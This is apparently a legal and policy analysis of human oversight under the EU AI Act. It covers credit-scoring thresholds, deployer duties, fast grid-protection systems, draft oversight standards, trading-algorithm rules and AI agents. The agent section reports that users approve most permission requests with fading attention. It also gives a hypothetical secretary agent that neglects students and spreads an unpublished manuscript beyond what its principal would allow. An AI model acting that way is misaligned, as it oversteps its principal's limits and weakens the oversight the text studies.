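Since SCHUFA, courts have mostly dealt with what people may learn about an automated decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided by the Court of Justice in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good. The Court held that people in her position can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Without this explanation, an applicant can ask for human intervention but has little idea what to tell the reviewer.

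Authorities enforce these duties too. On 30 September 2025 the Hamburg data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000, as datenschutz notizen reports. The company had rejected credit card applications automatically and, when customers asked why, replied with standard phrases. The authority fined it for the poor explanations, not for the lack of a person in the process.

German courts have found the SCHUFA judgment hard to apply. In September 2026 the legal scholar Ruth Janal criticised their record in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung* (2026), using the title to accuse them of following a "principle of ineffectiveness". In October the Federal Court of Justice sent four cases against SCHUFA back to the appeal court in Dresden. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the judges found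 six appeal courts had demanded too much proof from consumers. They also held that SCHUFA cannot refuse to explain how it weighs each type of data simply by invoking trade secrecy. The burden of proof matters a great deal in these disputes because an applicant can rarely see how much a lender relied on her score.

None of these rulings interprets Article 14 of the AI Act. A Bulgarian case, *Yettel Bulgaria*, may lead the Court of Justice to address how the Act treats automated decisions. A telecoms company sued a customer over unpaid bills, and the customer objected to how the company's software had calculated them. In November 2024 the Sofia District Court referred 17 questions, some about human review, according to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025). The first question in EUR-Lex's *‘YETTEL BULGARIA’ EAD v FB* (2025),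 the official notice of the case, concerns Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems. There was no sign of a judgment by early December 2026. Calculating phone bills is not among the high-risk uses in Annex III, so the Court could answer the Bulgarian judges without addressing who must look at a credit score.

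## Approving a deployment and dividing the settings between provider and deployer

Before a loan officer can question a credit score, someone has to decide that the bank may use the scoring system. The bank's risk committee gave this deployment approval for consumer loans but not for mortgages.

The AI Act does not require this kind of approval for credit scoring, although EU financial rules require one for trading algorithms. The Act does require one procedure from the provider and another from the deployer before launch, and the bank could mistake either for an approval.

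### Approval and the Act's two assessments

Before selling the system, the software company, as provider, must carry out a conformity assessment under Article 43 to check that the system meets the Act's requirements, including Article 14. For credit scoring, the company does this itself, without an outside body. A successful assessment allows the product onto the EU market, but it does not show that this bank should use it for these loans, because the company may never have seen the bank's applicants.

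The deployer carries out the fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27. The duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and anyone who uses high-risk AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. The bank must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups the system could harm, how people will oversee it, and what the bank will do if harm occurs. It sends the result to the market surveillance authority but need not wait for a reply. Article 27 does not forbid the bank to deploy the system if the assessment is unfavourable, so someone still has to read the assessment and decide whether to go ahead.

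The European Union's 2026 Omnibus made this assessment easier to complete. The bank may copy or refer to relevant parts of its data protection assessment, and the Commission's AI Office must develop a template questionnaire. But these changes also make it easier for the bank to fill in the form without thinking about the particular loans.

| | Who does it | When | What it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
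| Conformity assessment | Provider, in some cases with an outside body | Before sale, and again after a substantial modification | Whether the system meets the Act's requirements |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Deployer | Before first use, with later updates | Whom this use could harm, and what the deployer will do about it |
| Deployment approval | Deployer | Before first use, and later if its terms say so | Whether to use the system, for what and on whom |
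| Day-to-day oversight | People whom the deployer assigns | During use | Whether someone should intervene now |

Baum and colleagues make a similar distinction. They treat design reviews, audits and organisational governance as separate forms of oversight and use "human oversight" only for reducing risks while a system is running. In their terms, the committee's first approval is governance.

### A gate for every output or for none

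The committee's approval is hard to classify under Baum and Laux's distinction between a gate, who must act before anything takes effect, and a switch, who can only step in. The system would never have scored anyone without the approval, so the committee seems to be a gate for all 10,000 scores a week, including those produced years later. By the same reasoning, the technician who connected the server is a gate too. But the committee never sees an application and takes no further action before each score appears, so it also seems to be a gate for none of them.

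The committee's role depends on which process and which moment we consider. It is a gate for the launch, but not for a score produced on a Tuesday in June, because that score appears even if the committee does nothing that day. The committee is a switch for the whole stream of scores if it can still withdraw its approval; otherwise, it has no part in overseeing them.

Johann Laux took a broader view of oversight in 2024, before he developed this taxonomy with Baum. He called people whose judgement shapes a system's initial output "first-degree" overseers, and people who correct it afterwards "second-degree" overseers. He acknowledged that developers who set a threshold shape the output, but would count them as overseers only case by case. His earlier account supports the broad reading more than the later taxonomy does, because oversight in the later one is always corrective.

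### Approvals that expire

If the committee approves the system once and never reviews its decision, the system could go on refusing people after all the members have retired and nobody at the bank remembers the approval.

Now suppose the approval expires after 12 months. The bank then needs the committee's approval each year to keep using the system, and has to stop if the committee forgets to meet. An annual review looks similar in a policy document, but it lets use continue unless someone objects, so the bank could keep using the system after a missed meeting.

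The approval should list what committee members must see before they vote to renew it, such as complaints, overrides by loan officers and the estimated number of wrongful refusals. Otherwise, the committee can renew an expiring approval without looking at the results. A renewal that responds to such findings fits the Dagstuhl researchers' definition of oversight, which requires both monitoring and intervention.

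Some problems cannot wait a year, so the approval also needs triggers for an early review. The bank might require one whenever the weekly refusal rate falls below 13% or rises above 17%. It needs the lower limit as well as the upper one because an alarm that responded only to increases would have missed the earlier example of drift, in which refusals fell to 12%.

Even a two-sided trigger misses faults that affect small groups. If the parental leave fault adds 60 refusals a week, the overall rate rises only from 15% to 15.6%. The committee could also require a review when a data supplier changes its records, the provider releases a new version, or several complaints are similar. To compare refusals by ethnicity, the bank would need sensitive data. Since the Omnibus, deployers of high-risk systems are allowed, but not required, to process such data in exceptional cases to detect bias, if this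 is strictly necessary and other data would not suffice.

The power to withdraw approval is of little use if the bank cannot manage without the system. Reading every application by hand would take 21 full-time employees, and a bank that has dismissed them will hesitate to suspend the system. A non-binding guide to Article 14 from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), mentions a continuity plan that lets the process resume after someone shuts the system down. For the bank, this could mean keeping enough trained staff to process urgent loans and telling other applicants to expect a delay.

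### Prior authorisation of live face recognition

The Act does require prior approval for a very different use, real-time remote biometric identification by police in public places, such as matching passers-by against a watch list. Article 5 prohibits this except for a few purposes, including finding missing people and suspects in serious crimes. Even then, Article 5(3) requires a judge or an independent administrative authority to authorise each use in advance. In an emergency the police may start first and apply within 24 hours, but if the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the results.

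The authority may approve a deployment only for the period, place and people that are strictly necessary. Suppose a judge allows the police to look for one murder suspect at one railway station from Friday to Sunday. The cameras scan 200,000 people and raise 12 alerts, none of which the judge sees.

The same provision forbids basing a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person solely on the system's output, so the police cannot arrest someone merely because of an alert. Article 14(5) also requires two people to check the match, unless national or EU law sets that requirement aside. A person must still assess each match even when an independent judge has approved using the system to look for one face for three days.

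This counts against the broad reading. Its defenders can reply that Article 5 deals with a practice the EU otherwise bans, and that a refused loan is less serious than an arrest. Those differences explain why the bank needs no judge, but not why approval by the bank's own committee, which has an interest in the result and may have set no time limit, should achieve more than approval by a judge.

### What the provider leaves to the bank

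Even after the committee approves the system, the bank cannot choose the settings freely, because the software company, as provider, identifies the oversight measures under Article 14(3). The company could program the interface to reject any threshold outside a certain range, or state the range in the manual and rely on the bank to respect it.

Article 13 governs that manual, the instructions for use. The manual must describe the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it creates risks, and the human oversight measures. It must also list any changes the provider had planned at the time of the conformity assessment. The article does not expressly require a range of permitted thresholds, but accuracy figures mean little without one. For example, the system catches 70% of defaulters and flags 8.9% of good payers only at a threshold of 600 points, or a 20% risk.

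A planned European standard, EN 18229-1, may make these instructions more uniform. According to *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), an article from the German technology association VDE, the standard will cover what the instructions should contain on oversight, including the competence that a deployer's overseers need.

The bank must follow the instructions under Article 26(1). Under Article 26(5), it must monitor the system on the basis of those instructions and, where relevant, inform the provider. The duty to inform matters for the settings because the company chose its range from test data, while the bank learns which borrowers actually repay. If the bank does not share those results, the company may continue to recommend a range that no longer suits real applicants.

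The provider has no control over some conditions. The company can put a warning beside each score, but the bank decides whether an officer has five minutes or fifteen for each file. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the Act's provisions on over-reliance, describes an uneven division of responsibility and concludes that the focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance.

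In its guide, AESIA also leaves a large choice to the deployer, who decides whether a person validates each action beforehand or can only reverse it afterwards, while the provider builds the mechanisms for either arrangement.

### A threshold of 0.40

Suppose the company's instructions allow thresholds from 0.15 to 0.30, where the threshold is the risk of default above which the system refuses an applicant. If the bank loses €2,000 on each defaulter, then under the cost rule this range limits the value it can place on a wrongful refusal to between about €350 and €860. The committee that earlier doubled the cost of a wrongful refusal to €1,000 wanted a threshold of 0.33, which would be outside the range.

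The bank now raises the threshold to 0.40. Compared with 0.30, it lends to another 200 applicants a week. If the system is calibrated, about 130 of them will benefit from the loan and repay it, while about 70 will default and be left with debts they cannot pay.

If the range is a condition of use, the bank has breached Article 26(1), even if it had good reasons. The maximum fine for breaching a deployer's duties is generally €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

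Under Article 25(1)(b), anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system becomes its provider, as long as the system remains high-risk. The bank has therefore also become a provider if its change meets the definition in Article 3(23). The change must come after the system goes on the market or into service, and the provider must not have foreseen or planned it in the initial conformity assessment. It must also either affect compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or modify the intended purpose.

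The company did not plan for 0.40, so the first part of the definition is probably met. The bank cannot know whether the change affects compliance until somebody tests the system at that threshold. Suppose the company never tested thresholds above 0.30, and people with short credit histories whose stated risk is between 30% and 40% actually default 55% of the time. The new threshold then makes the system much less accurate for them than the instructions led the bank to expect, which could affect compliance with the accuracy requirement in Article 15. If tests showed that the system worked equally well at 0.40, the bank would have broken the instructions without substantially modifying the system.

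The company might argue instead that the bank has changed the intended purpose, since that includes the conditions of use in the instructions. This argument is too broad, because it would turn almost every deployer that disregards an instruction into a provider and leave little effect for the deployer's duty under Article 26(1) to follow the instructions.

The closest published example is in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) by the think tank CERRE, part of a series that received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. In it, a retailer's HR department uses the vendor's interface to lower the cut-off for shortlisting job applicants. CERRE observes that this can shift the system's risks even though no code or training data has changed, and leaves open whether the modification is substantial. The retailer has a better defence than the bank, because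 a vendor that supplies a control presumably expects customers to use it, while the software company expressly excluded 0.40.

The answer could also depend on where the bank stores the threshold. If the company's software returns only a probability and the bank's own loan platform turns it into a refusal, the bank can argue that it changed its lending process and not the AI system. But the same people would get loans wherever the threshold is stored, so its location would be a poor basis for deciding who has a provider's duties.

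CERRE suggests that guidance should cover changes to human oversight arrangements as well as to safety thresholds. A bank that kept its threshold at 0.20 but stopped sending uncertain cases to loan officers might therefore face the same question.

The same might be true of a committee that widens its approval. If the instructions limit the system to consumer loans and the committee approves it for mortgages, the change of purpose is more obvious than it is with a new threshold. But CERRE considers the law unclear when the new use is in the same high-risk category, as it is here.

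### If the bank becomes the provider

A substantial modification would be expensive for the bank, which would need a new conformity assessment, technical documentation and a quality management system. The bank would not have to repeat tests on aspects that the change did not affect, by analogy with the Commission's general guidance on product rules, which CERRE cites.

The software company would no longer count as the provider of that particular system. Under the amended Article 25(2), it would still have to give the bank sufficient technical documentation, tell it about known limitations and failure modes, and provide access for testing where relevant. But as CERRE points out, the Act does not appear to require the bank to tell the company about the change, so the company might go on describing a system that the bank no longer uses.

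More simply, the bank can ask the company to test thresholds up to 0.40 and extend the range, or it can keep the threshold at 0.30 and have loan officers decide the 200 cases a week between 0.30 and 0.40. At 15 minutes each, these cases would take 50 hours a week. The officers may accept anyone they judge able to repay, since Article 14 expects overseers to be able to override the system. Telling them to accept all 200 would have the same effect as setting the threshold at 0.40.

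Providers can influence how often these disputes arise. A provider that includes thresholds from 0.05 to 0.60 in its conformity assessment spares customers who stay within that range a new assessment, but it has to show that the system meets the requirements throughout the range. A narrower range is cheaper to test but leaves more of the work to customers that need a threshold outside it. CERRE also raises the possibility of periodic checks on whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification.

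### Whether a committee can be the overseer

Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign human oversight to natural persons, meaning human beings rather than companies or other legal entities. The members of a risk committee are natural persons, although the committee itself is not. The article uses the plural, so its wording does not prevent the bank from assigning oversight to five people who also sit on a committee.

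Each of the five members must have the necessary competence, training and authority, but a member with only one vote in five has no authority to stop the system when a data feed fails. Competence may also be uneven, if one member understands calibration and the other four rely on her. And if the committee meets once a quarter, the system processes about 130,000 applications between meetings. The bank would be safer if it kept approval and major changes with the committee and named the risk manager and the duty manager as overseers, with the power to suspend the system without a vote.

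EU policy on general-purpose AI models gives management bodies a more explicit role. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how providers should divide responsibility for systemic risk into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, with management bodies overseeing the allocation of resources. The code does not interpret Article 26(2) and applies to model providers, not banks, but the division would suit the bank, whose committee could oversee the risk while the risk manager monitors it and an internal auditor checks both.

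### Checking the overseers

Even well-chosen overseers can lack skill or have reasons to look away. Laux's 2024 proposal starts from this problem. He draws on the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that people can trust democratic institutions precisely because those institutions assume that officials may fail: terms of office end, and courts review decisions. Laux calls the equivalent for AI "institutionalised distrust" and proposes six principles:

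- Justification: an organisation gives written reasons for using the system and, ideally, evidence that its form of oversight works.
- Periodical mandates: auditors rotate, so that they have less reason to please a client who might hire them again.
- Collective decisions: several people decide together, which makes it harder for one person with bad motives to prevail.
- Limited competence of institutions: overseeing bodies have limited powers and check one another.
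- Justiciability and accountability: affected people can challenge decisions, and overseers may be liable for their failures.
- Transparency: the organisation discloses how its oversight works and how well the overseers perform.

At the bank, the principle of limited competence would mean that the committee that chose the threshold should not be the only body to judge its effects. Its members would have to admit their own mistake to change the threshold, while an internal auditor would have less to lose by recommending a change.

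Laux expects the principles to improve overseers' incentives but is less sure that they will improve competence. Rotation removes people just as they learn to recognise a faulty score. Groups can correct individual errors or amplify them, and he thinks two people are almost always too few to gain from pooling their judgements. He designed the principles mainly for public institutions and derived them from democratic theory, without testing them on overseers. They are a reasonable checklist for a bank, but no one has measured how many wrongful refusals they would prevent.

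### Tests before the first real applicant

AESIA's guide suggests practical ways to produce some of the evidence that Laux asks for. It recommends that the deployer run acceptance tests to confirm that the system meets the requirements of the process it will support. It also suggests a "forced error" mode that makes the system produce wrong outputs, so that the deployer can see whether staff notice them. The provider would supply this mode for test environments only, because planted errors could cause harm in live use.

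The bank could mix 20 false scores into 200 test applications. If an officer catches 14, she detects 70% of the errors in the test, but with so few errors her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. She may also be more alert during a test than during ordinary work. The test is therefore more useful for identifying officers who catch almost nothing than for ranking the good ones.

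The guide also calls for a governance model that covers the system from design to use and involves managers, technicians, lawyers and auditors. Staff should be trained and then assessed on what they have learned. The deployer should document how much autonomy the system has, and the system should record its proposal and the person's final decision. With those records, the bank could see how often officers depart from the recommendation, but not whether they were right to.

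AESIA is stricter on individual review than the wording of Article 14. It says high-risk uses usually need a person to validate each action, even when there are many, and it does not particularly recommend correcting actions afterwards because some harm is hard to reverse. In its insulin pump example, a doctor validates or adjusts each proposed dose, whereas clinicians in the Dagstuhl example review pump data only every quarter. AESIA's guide is not binding, but a Spanish bank that refuses applicants automatically should be ready to explain why no person validates each refusal.

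## Systems too fast for a person to intervene

Some systems cause harm before anyone can react. Suppose a power company uses an AI system that detects faults on its lines and disconnects a faulty line within 50 milliseconds. If a storm brings down a live cable, the system can cut the power before anyone touches it. If it mistakes an ordinary surge for a fault, it cuts off every home on that line. A person needs about 200 milliseconds to react to a flash of light, so nobody in the control room can prevent a wrong disconnection. The system is probably high-risk, because Annex III covers safety components in the supply of electricity.

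Emergency braking is a more familiar example, but Article 14 does not apply to it directly, because vehicle law is listed in Section B of Annex I, which the Act leaves mostly to sectoral rules. The bank's system also produces a score in milliseconds, but its speed matters less because staff can usually correct a refusal in time to help the applicant. Speed is a serious problem for oversight when the harm is irreversible and happens before anyone can react.

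### The dilemma

The runtime reading seems to fail here, since nobody can intervene in a disconnection that takes 50 milliseconds. That appears to leave only two possibilities:

- The limits that people set in advance, such as the system's sensitivity and the list of lines it may disconnect, count as sufficient oversight. The broad reading is then right, at least for fast systems.
- The system cannot comply with Article 14, so nobody may lawfully sell or use it in the EU.

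The second possibility could make people less safe. The company could comply by buying a slower system that waits ten seconds for an engineer to confirm each disconnection, but a fallen cable would then stay live for those ten seconds. Under Article 14(2), oversight is meant to reduce risks to health and safety, and a reading that forces the company to choose the more dangerous system works against that aim.

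But the first possibility rewards providers for making systems faster. If engineers have five seconds to cancel an action, the provider could remove the delay and then argue that nobody needs to be able to monitor the system. Almost any software can act faster than a person, so the exception could cover most high-risk systems. A defender of the broad reading might therefore limit it to tasks that need the speed, such as cutting power to a fallen cable. This restriction is sensible, but Article 14 does not state it, and a provider would have to derive it from the words "as appropriate and proportionate".

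### What people can still do at runtime

Both possibilities rest on the assumption that intervening means stopping a particular output. Article 14(4) also covers monitoring the system's operation and bringing it to a halt "in a safe state". The engineer cannot prevent the first wrong disconnection, but she may be able to prevent later ones by halting the system.

Suppose a software update causes the system to mistake the surge from factory machines for a fault, and it wrongly disconnects a line every six minutes, day and night. The damage depends on how the company has arranged its oversight:

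| Arrangement | Wrong disconnections before the system stops |
|---|---|
| An engineer reviews the logs every 30 days | Up to 7,200 |
| An engineer reviews the logs every day | Up to 240 |
| The third disconnection in an hour alerts an engineer, who stops the system 15 minutes later | 5 |
| The system stops automatically after the third disconnection in an hour | 3 |

The automatic halt works best here, but no person carries it out, and it is another limit that someone set in advance. It contributes to human oversight if the system then stays off until an engineer has looked at the three cases and decided whether to restart it. If the system restarts by itself an hour later, it could keep wrongly disconnecting three lines at a time indefinitely.

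A halt can also come when the company most needs the system. A storm might cause 20 real faults in an hour, and the system would switch itself off after the third. Stopping a credit-scoring system mainly delays loans, but stopping this one could leave live cables on the ground. Its safe state might therefore be to hand over to older relays with fixed settings. The provider and the company have to prepare that fallback before launch, even though an engineer may decide during use when to switch to it.

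None of this helps the customer affected by the first error. If she depends on a ventilator at home, she needs a backup battery, or a rule that the system may disconnect her line only when a second sensor confirms the fault. Protection against any single output has to come entirely from what people did beforehand. This is the best argument for the broad reading, but it does not mean that the company may leave the system unwatched for the next 7,199 errors.

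A few systems may act only once, with disastrous results if they are wrong. Reviewing the event afterwards is too late, and there is no later output to stop. People can still monitor such a system while it waits and disable it if a sensor fails. If the remaining risk is still too high, the system should not be on the market anyway, because Article 9 requires the provider to reduce it to an acceptable level. The second possibility may be correct for these systems, but that is not a reason to reject the runtime reading.

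### The draft European standard

Providers of fast systems may get more detailed instructions from a European standard on human oversight, currently in draft as prEN 18229-3. CEN and CENELEC, the private organisations responsible for European standards in most technical fields, are developing it through a joint committee on AI. In February 2026 the committee still planned to cover human oversight, logging and transparency together in Part 1 of the series, according to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)'s *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). That is why VDE expected the oversight rules in EN 18229-1, but by the summer oversight had its own part.

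BSI, the British standards body, published the draft for comment on 30 July 2026, according to its catalogue entry, *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). In Germany, the public enquiry was open for comments until 7 October. The draft is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It is not specific to any sector, so the providers of the power company's system and the bank's system could both use it.

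The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards institute, shows that the drafters considered speed. The part on risk management has one clause on the "reaction timeframe" and another on the "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". A later part divides oversight measures into three categories:

- retrospective review, such as the engineer's daily check of the logs;
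- alert-triggered intervention, such as stopping the system after the third disconnection;
- continuous monitoring, such as watching the lines from the control room.

The examples are not from the draft. All three category titles refer to observing or reacting to a system, and none contains "configuration" or "approval". This fits the runtime reading better than the broad one.

But clause titles are weak evidence. Judging by its title, the clause on infeasibility could permit reliance on retrospective review, require an automatic halt or rule out some systems. Settings could also appear under another heading, such as "selection and documentation of measures". "Safe state transition" is listed among the functions for intervention, with disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, but it is unclear from the heading whether a person or the software must start the transition.

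### Presumption of conformity

Harmonised standards are voluntary, but a provider that follows one has a presumption of conformity once the European Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards, public authorities then bear the burden of proving non-compliance.

If the standard accepted daily review combined with an automatic halt for systems like the power company's, a provider that followed it would not have to prove from scratch that this arrangement is effective oversight. An authority that considered daily review too slow would have to show why. The standard could therefore influence how companies interpret Article 14 long before a court does.

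The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) requires the specifications on human oversight to cover all elements of Article 14. The Act does not define "human oversight", and the request forbids the standard's drafters to define such terms in a way that contradicts the lawmakers' intent. If a standard covers a requirement only partly, an annex must state what is missing, and the presumption of conformity does not cover that part. A standard that dealt only with settings would therefore leave the provider to prove separately that people can monitor and stop the system.

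The presumption also gives the bank and the power company little help as deployers. The Commission asked for standards on the requirements for high-risk systems in Articles 9 to 15, quality management and conformity assessment, but not on the deployer's duties in Article 26. A bank that buys a system built to the standard still has to show that it has assigned oversight to competent people.

Private bodies write these harmonised standards, but the Court of Justice considers them part of EU law, as the European Ombudsman pointed out in a letter to the Commission (Anjinho, 2025). Before publishing the reference to a standard, the Commission must check that the standard satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover. If the oversight standard accepted advance settings alone as human oversight, the Commission would have to decide whether that satisfies Article 14, and the Court could still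 disagree.

### Where the draft stands

CEN and CENELEC missed two deadlines for the AI standards, in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research. The oversight standard was still in development two weeks after its enquiry closed.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the usual formal vote on these standards if the enquiry result is positive. They would then deal with the comments in the next version. If this happens with the oversight standard, an objection made in September 2026 to the clause on infeasibility may not change the first edition, which providers would probably be using when the high-risk rules begin to apply in December 2027.

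A negative result would cause further delay. The quality management draft failed its enquiry in January 2026, after drawing 1,288 comments, and the standard came out about nine months later, in October. With the same delay, the oversight standard would come out in mid-2027, and the Commission would still have to review it before publishing the reference. The Commission might also need to extend its request for the standards, which, as adopted in 2025, expires on 28 February 2027.

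Outsiders struggle to follow these decisions because confidentiality rules apply to the committee's ongoing work. On 27 November 2026, Anjinho asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### The rules for trading algorithms

The EU already has detailed rules for trading algorithms, which decide when to buy or sell, at what price and in what quantity, with little or no human intervention. Some send thousands of orders a second. Annex III of the AI Act does not list these algorithms as high-risk, so Article 14 does not apply to them. The trading rules still show how EU lawmakers have dealt with the practical problem of software that acts faster than people, though they cannot settle what Article 14 means.

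The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) applies to investment firms that use such algorithms. It combines measures that the broad reading would accept as oversight with others that people carry out during trading:

| Measure | What the firm must do |
|---|---|
| Authorisation (Article 5) | Have a person designated by senior management authorise each deployment or substantial update |
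| Preset limits (Article 8) | Set limits before deployment on the number of financial instruments, the price, value and number of orders, the positions the strategy may build up, and the number of trading venues |
| Pre-trade controls (Article 15) | Automatically block or cancel orders outside the permitted price range, and limit order values, volumes and message numbers |
| Real-time monitoring (Article 16) | Have the trader in charge and a risk control function watch all algorithmic trading while the firm is sending orders |
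| Kill function (Article 12) | Be able to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately |

The pre-trade controls include an automatic halt like the one the power company might use. After a set number of repeated executions, the trading system switches off until a designated staff member switches it on again. Monitoring systems must also raise an alert within five seconds of the relevant event, which is still slow compared with the speed at which an algorithm trades.

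Suppose an algorithm with a faulty price feed starts to buy shares at 2,000 orders a second, each worth €1,000. If the alert takes five seconds and the trader needs another 20 to use the kill function, the algorithm can buy €50 million of shares before it is stopped. The kill function cannot reverse those purchases because it cancels only unexecuted orders. If the firm has limited the algorithm's position to €2 million, the algorithm reaches that limit after one second, and the controls can block further purchases.

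The limit protects the firm during the 25 seconds when people cannot intervene, but it does not identify the faulty feed. An algorithm can also disrupt a market with orders that are each within the limits, for example by sending and cancelling them in a pattern that misleads other traders. Someone has to notice the pattern and stop it. According to its recitals, the regulation similarly requires several measures because different types of risk need different controls.

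A firm therefore breaks the rules if nobody monitors the trading, even if its limits are excellent and its authorisation was carefully considered. It also breaks them if its traders are attentive but it has set no limits. No rule requires a person to look at every order. Together, these requirements resemble the runtime reading, and they show that lawmakers can require live monitoring even when a system's individual actions are too fast for anyone to stop.

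The trading rules expressly require real-time monitoring, while Article 14 only requires that people be able to monitor. Supporters of the broad reading can fairly cite this difference with respect to the provider's duties, but Article 26(5) separately requires deployers to monitor high-risk systems. The trading rules also expressly require authorisation and preset limits, and Article 14 mentions neither, which counts against the broad reading.

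A better objection is that trading is easier to monitor. A trader can watch orders, positions and losses on a screen, and a sudden loss of €2 million is obvious. Wrongful loan refusals do not appear in the bank's accounts, and the power company may need days to establish which disconnections were unnecessary, so five-second alerts would be of little use for these errors.

An exchange can also cut off a trading firm's faulty algorithm, even if the firm hesitates. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires exchanges and other trading venues to have mechanisms to manage volatility and arrangements for suspending a member's access, and it requires members to operate their own kill function. Article 14 does not give anyone outside the bank the power to stop its credit-scoring system, so if the duty manager does not stop it, there may be nobody else who can do so that day.

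## AI agents working under limits set in advance

An AI agent is a system that receives a goal, plans how to reach it and then acts, for example by searching databases, sending messages or running programs. Trading algorithms are hard to oversee because each order takes a fraction of a second. An agent can be hard to oversee even when it is slow enough to watch, because it works through a long series of small steps that it chooses itself.

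Suppose the bank replaces its credit-scoring system with a lending agent. For each application, the agent reads the applicant's documents, looks up her payment history, writes to her if something is missing, and then grants or refuses the loan. The agent is also a high-risk system because it evaluates people's creditworthiness.

### Many small steps

If the agent takes 30 steps per application, 10,000 applications a week produce 300,000 steps. Approving each step in ten seconds would take about 830 hours a week, the same as spending five minutes reading each application. Approving steps would also be less useful than reading applications, because an officer who sees only "look up payment history" learns little about whether the applicant should get the loan.

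Auditing the agent's work afterwards takes less time but can miss harm that builds up from individually reasonable steps. Suppose 1,000 applicants a week have irregular incomes, and the agent asks each of them for three extra documents, which is reasonable in any single case. If 200 of them give up each week, the refusal rate does not rise, because the agent has not refused them. If the risk manager checks withdrawals only once a month, more than 800 people may have withdrawn before he notices.

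Baum and colleagues illustrate the problem with a secretary agent that handles dozens of items an hour for the head of a research group. It sorts her messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings and declines requests that seem unimportant. It has a good reason for declining each meeting, such as a full diary or a minor topic. Over a week, however, most of the meetings it declines are with students who want supervision, because they tend to ask at short notice. She regards mentoring as one of her main duties and would object to this pattern, but she cannot see it in any single refusal. The agent also forwards an unpublished manuscript to several people, each time for a plausible reason, until confidential work has spread much further than she would allow.

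She would lose most of the benefit of having the agent if she approved every reply herself, but if she looked only at monthly totals, the students would already have gone without supervision by the time she checked.

### How often people approve and interrupt

Most of the evidence on how people supervise agents comes from programming, where agents are most common. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked users for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

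Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they do object when they can see what it intends to do overall. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off.

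Anthropic also reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automatic check the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were also not working on their own projects and may have cared less about damage, which could explain a low refusal rate but not why it fell as sessions went on.

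People rarely interrupt agents while they work. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study of millions of interactions. New users let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong.

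*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real programming sessions, found a similar rate of interruptions, between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns. But users objected or asked for corrections after about 46% of their prompts, once the agent had finished its turn. Correcting the agent afterwards works well for code, which a programmer can usually change back, but it would not help the head of the research group once her manuscript had gone to the wrong person.

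In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use programming agents. While 57% said they watched the agent and intervened when needed, 64% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, and only 20% logged or audited what their agents did. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most of their agents' code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review. Developers who gave agents more freedom tended to check requests less and did not make up for it with other safeguards. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did, which is worrying for high-risk uses.

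In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners similar questions. Just under half said they read permission requests carefully, a fifth said they approved them by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. However, 69% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary. Both surveys relied on volunteers' accounts of their own behaviour, which may overstate how careful they are. Loan officers might behave differently from programmers, although they would probably understand less of what an agent was doing.

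### The normative agenda

Baum and colleagues propose that the principal, the person for whom the agent acts, should do much of the oversight before the agent starts. The principal writes a *normative agenda*, a documented and revisable statement of the goals, limits and reasons that apply to the agent's work.

They distinguish reasons that bear on a single action, such as a free hour in the diary, from more distant ones, such as the duty to mentor students. A self-driving car can brake for every pedestrian and still ignore the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Similarly, the secretary agent can have a good reason for every refusal and still neglect the students. The agenda is meant to make the more distant reasons explicit so that the agent can act on them and the principal can check whether it did.

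An agenda has four kinds of content. The table adds possible entries for the two agents:

| Content | What it sets out | Secretary agent | Lending agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purposes | What to pursue, and what comes first in a conflict | Answer mail promptly, but put students before journalists | Lend to people who can repay, and decide within three days |
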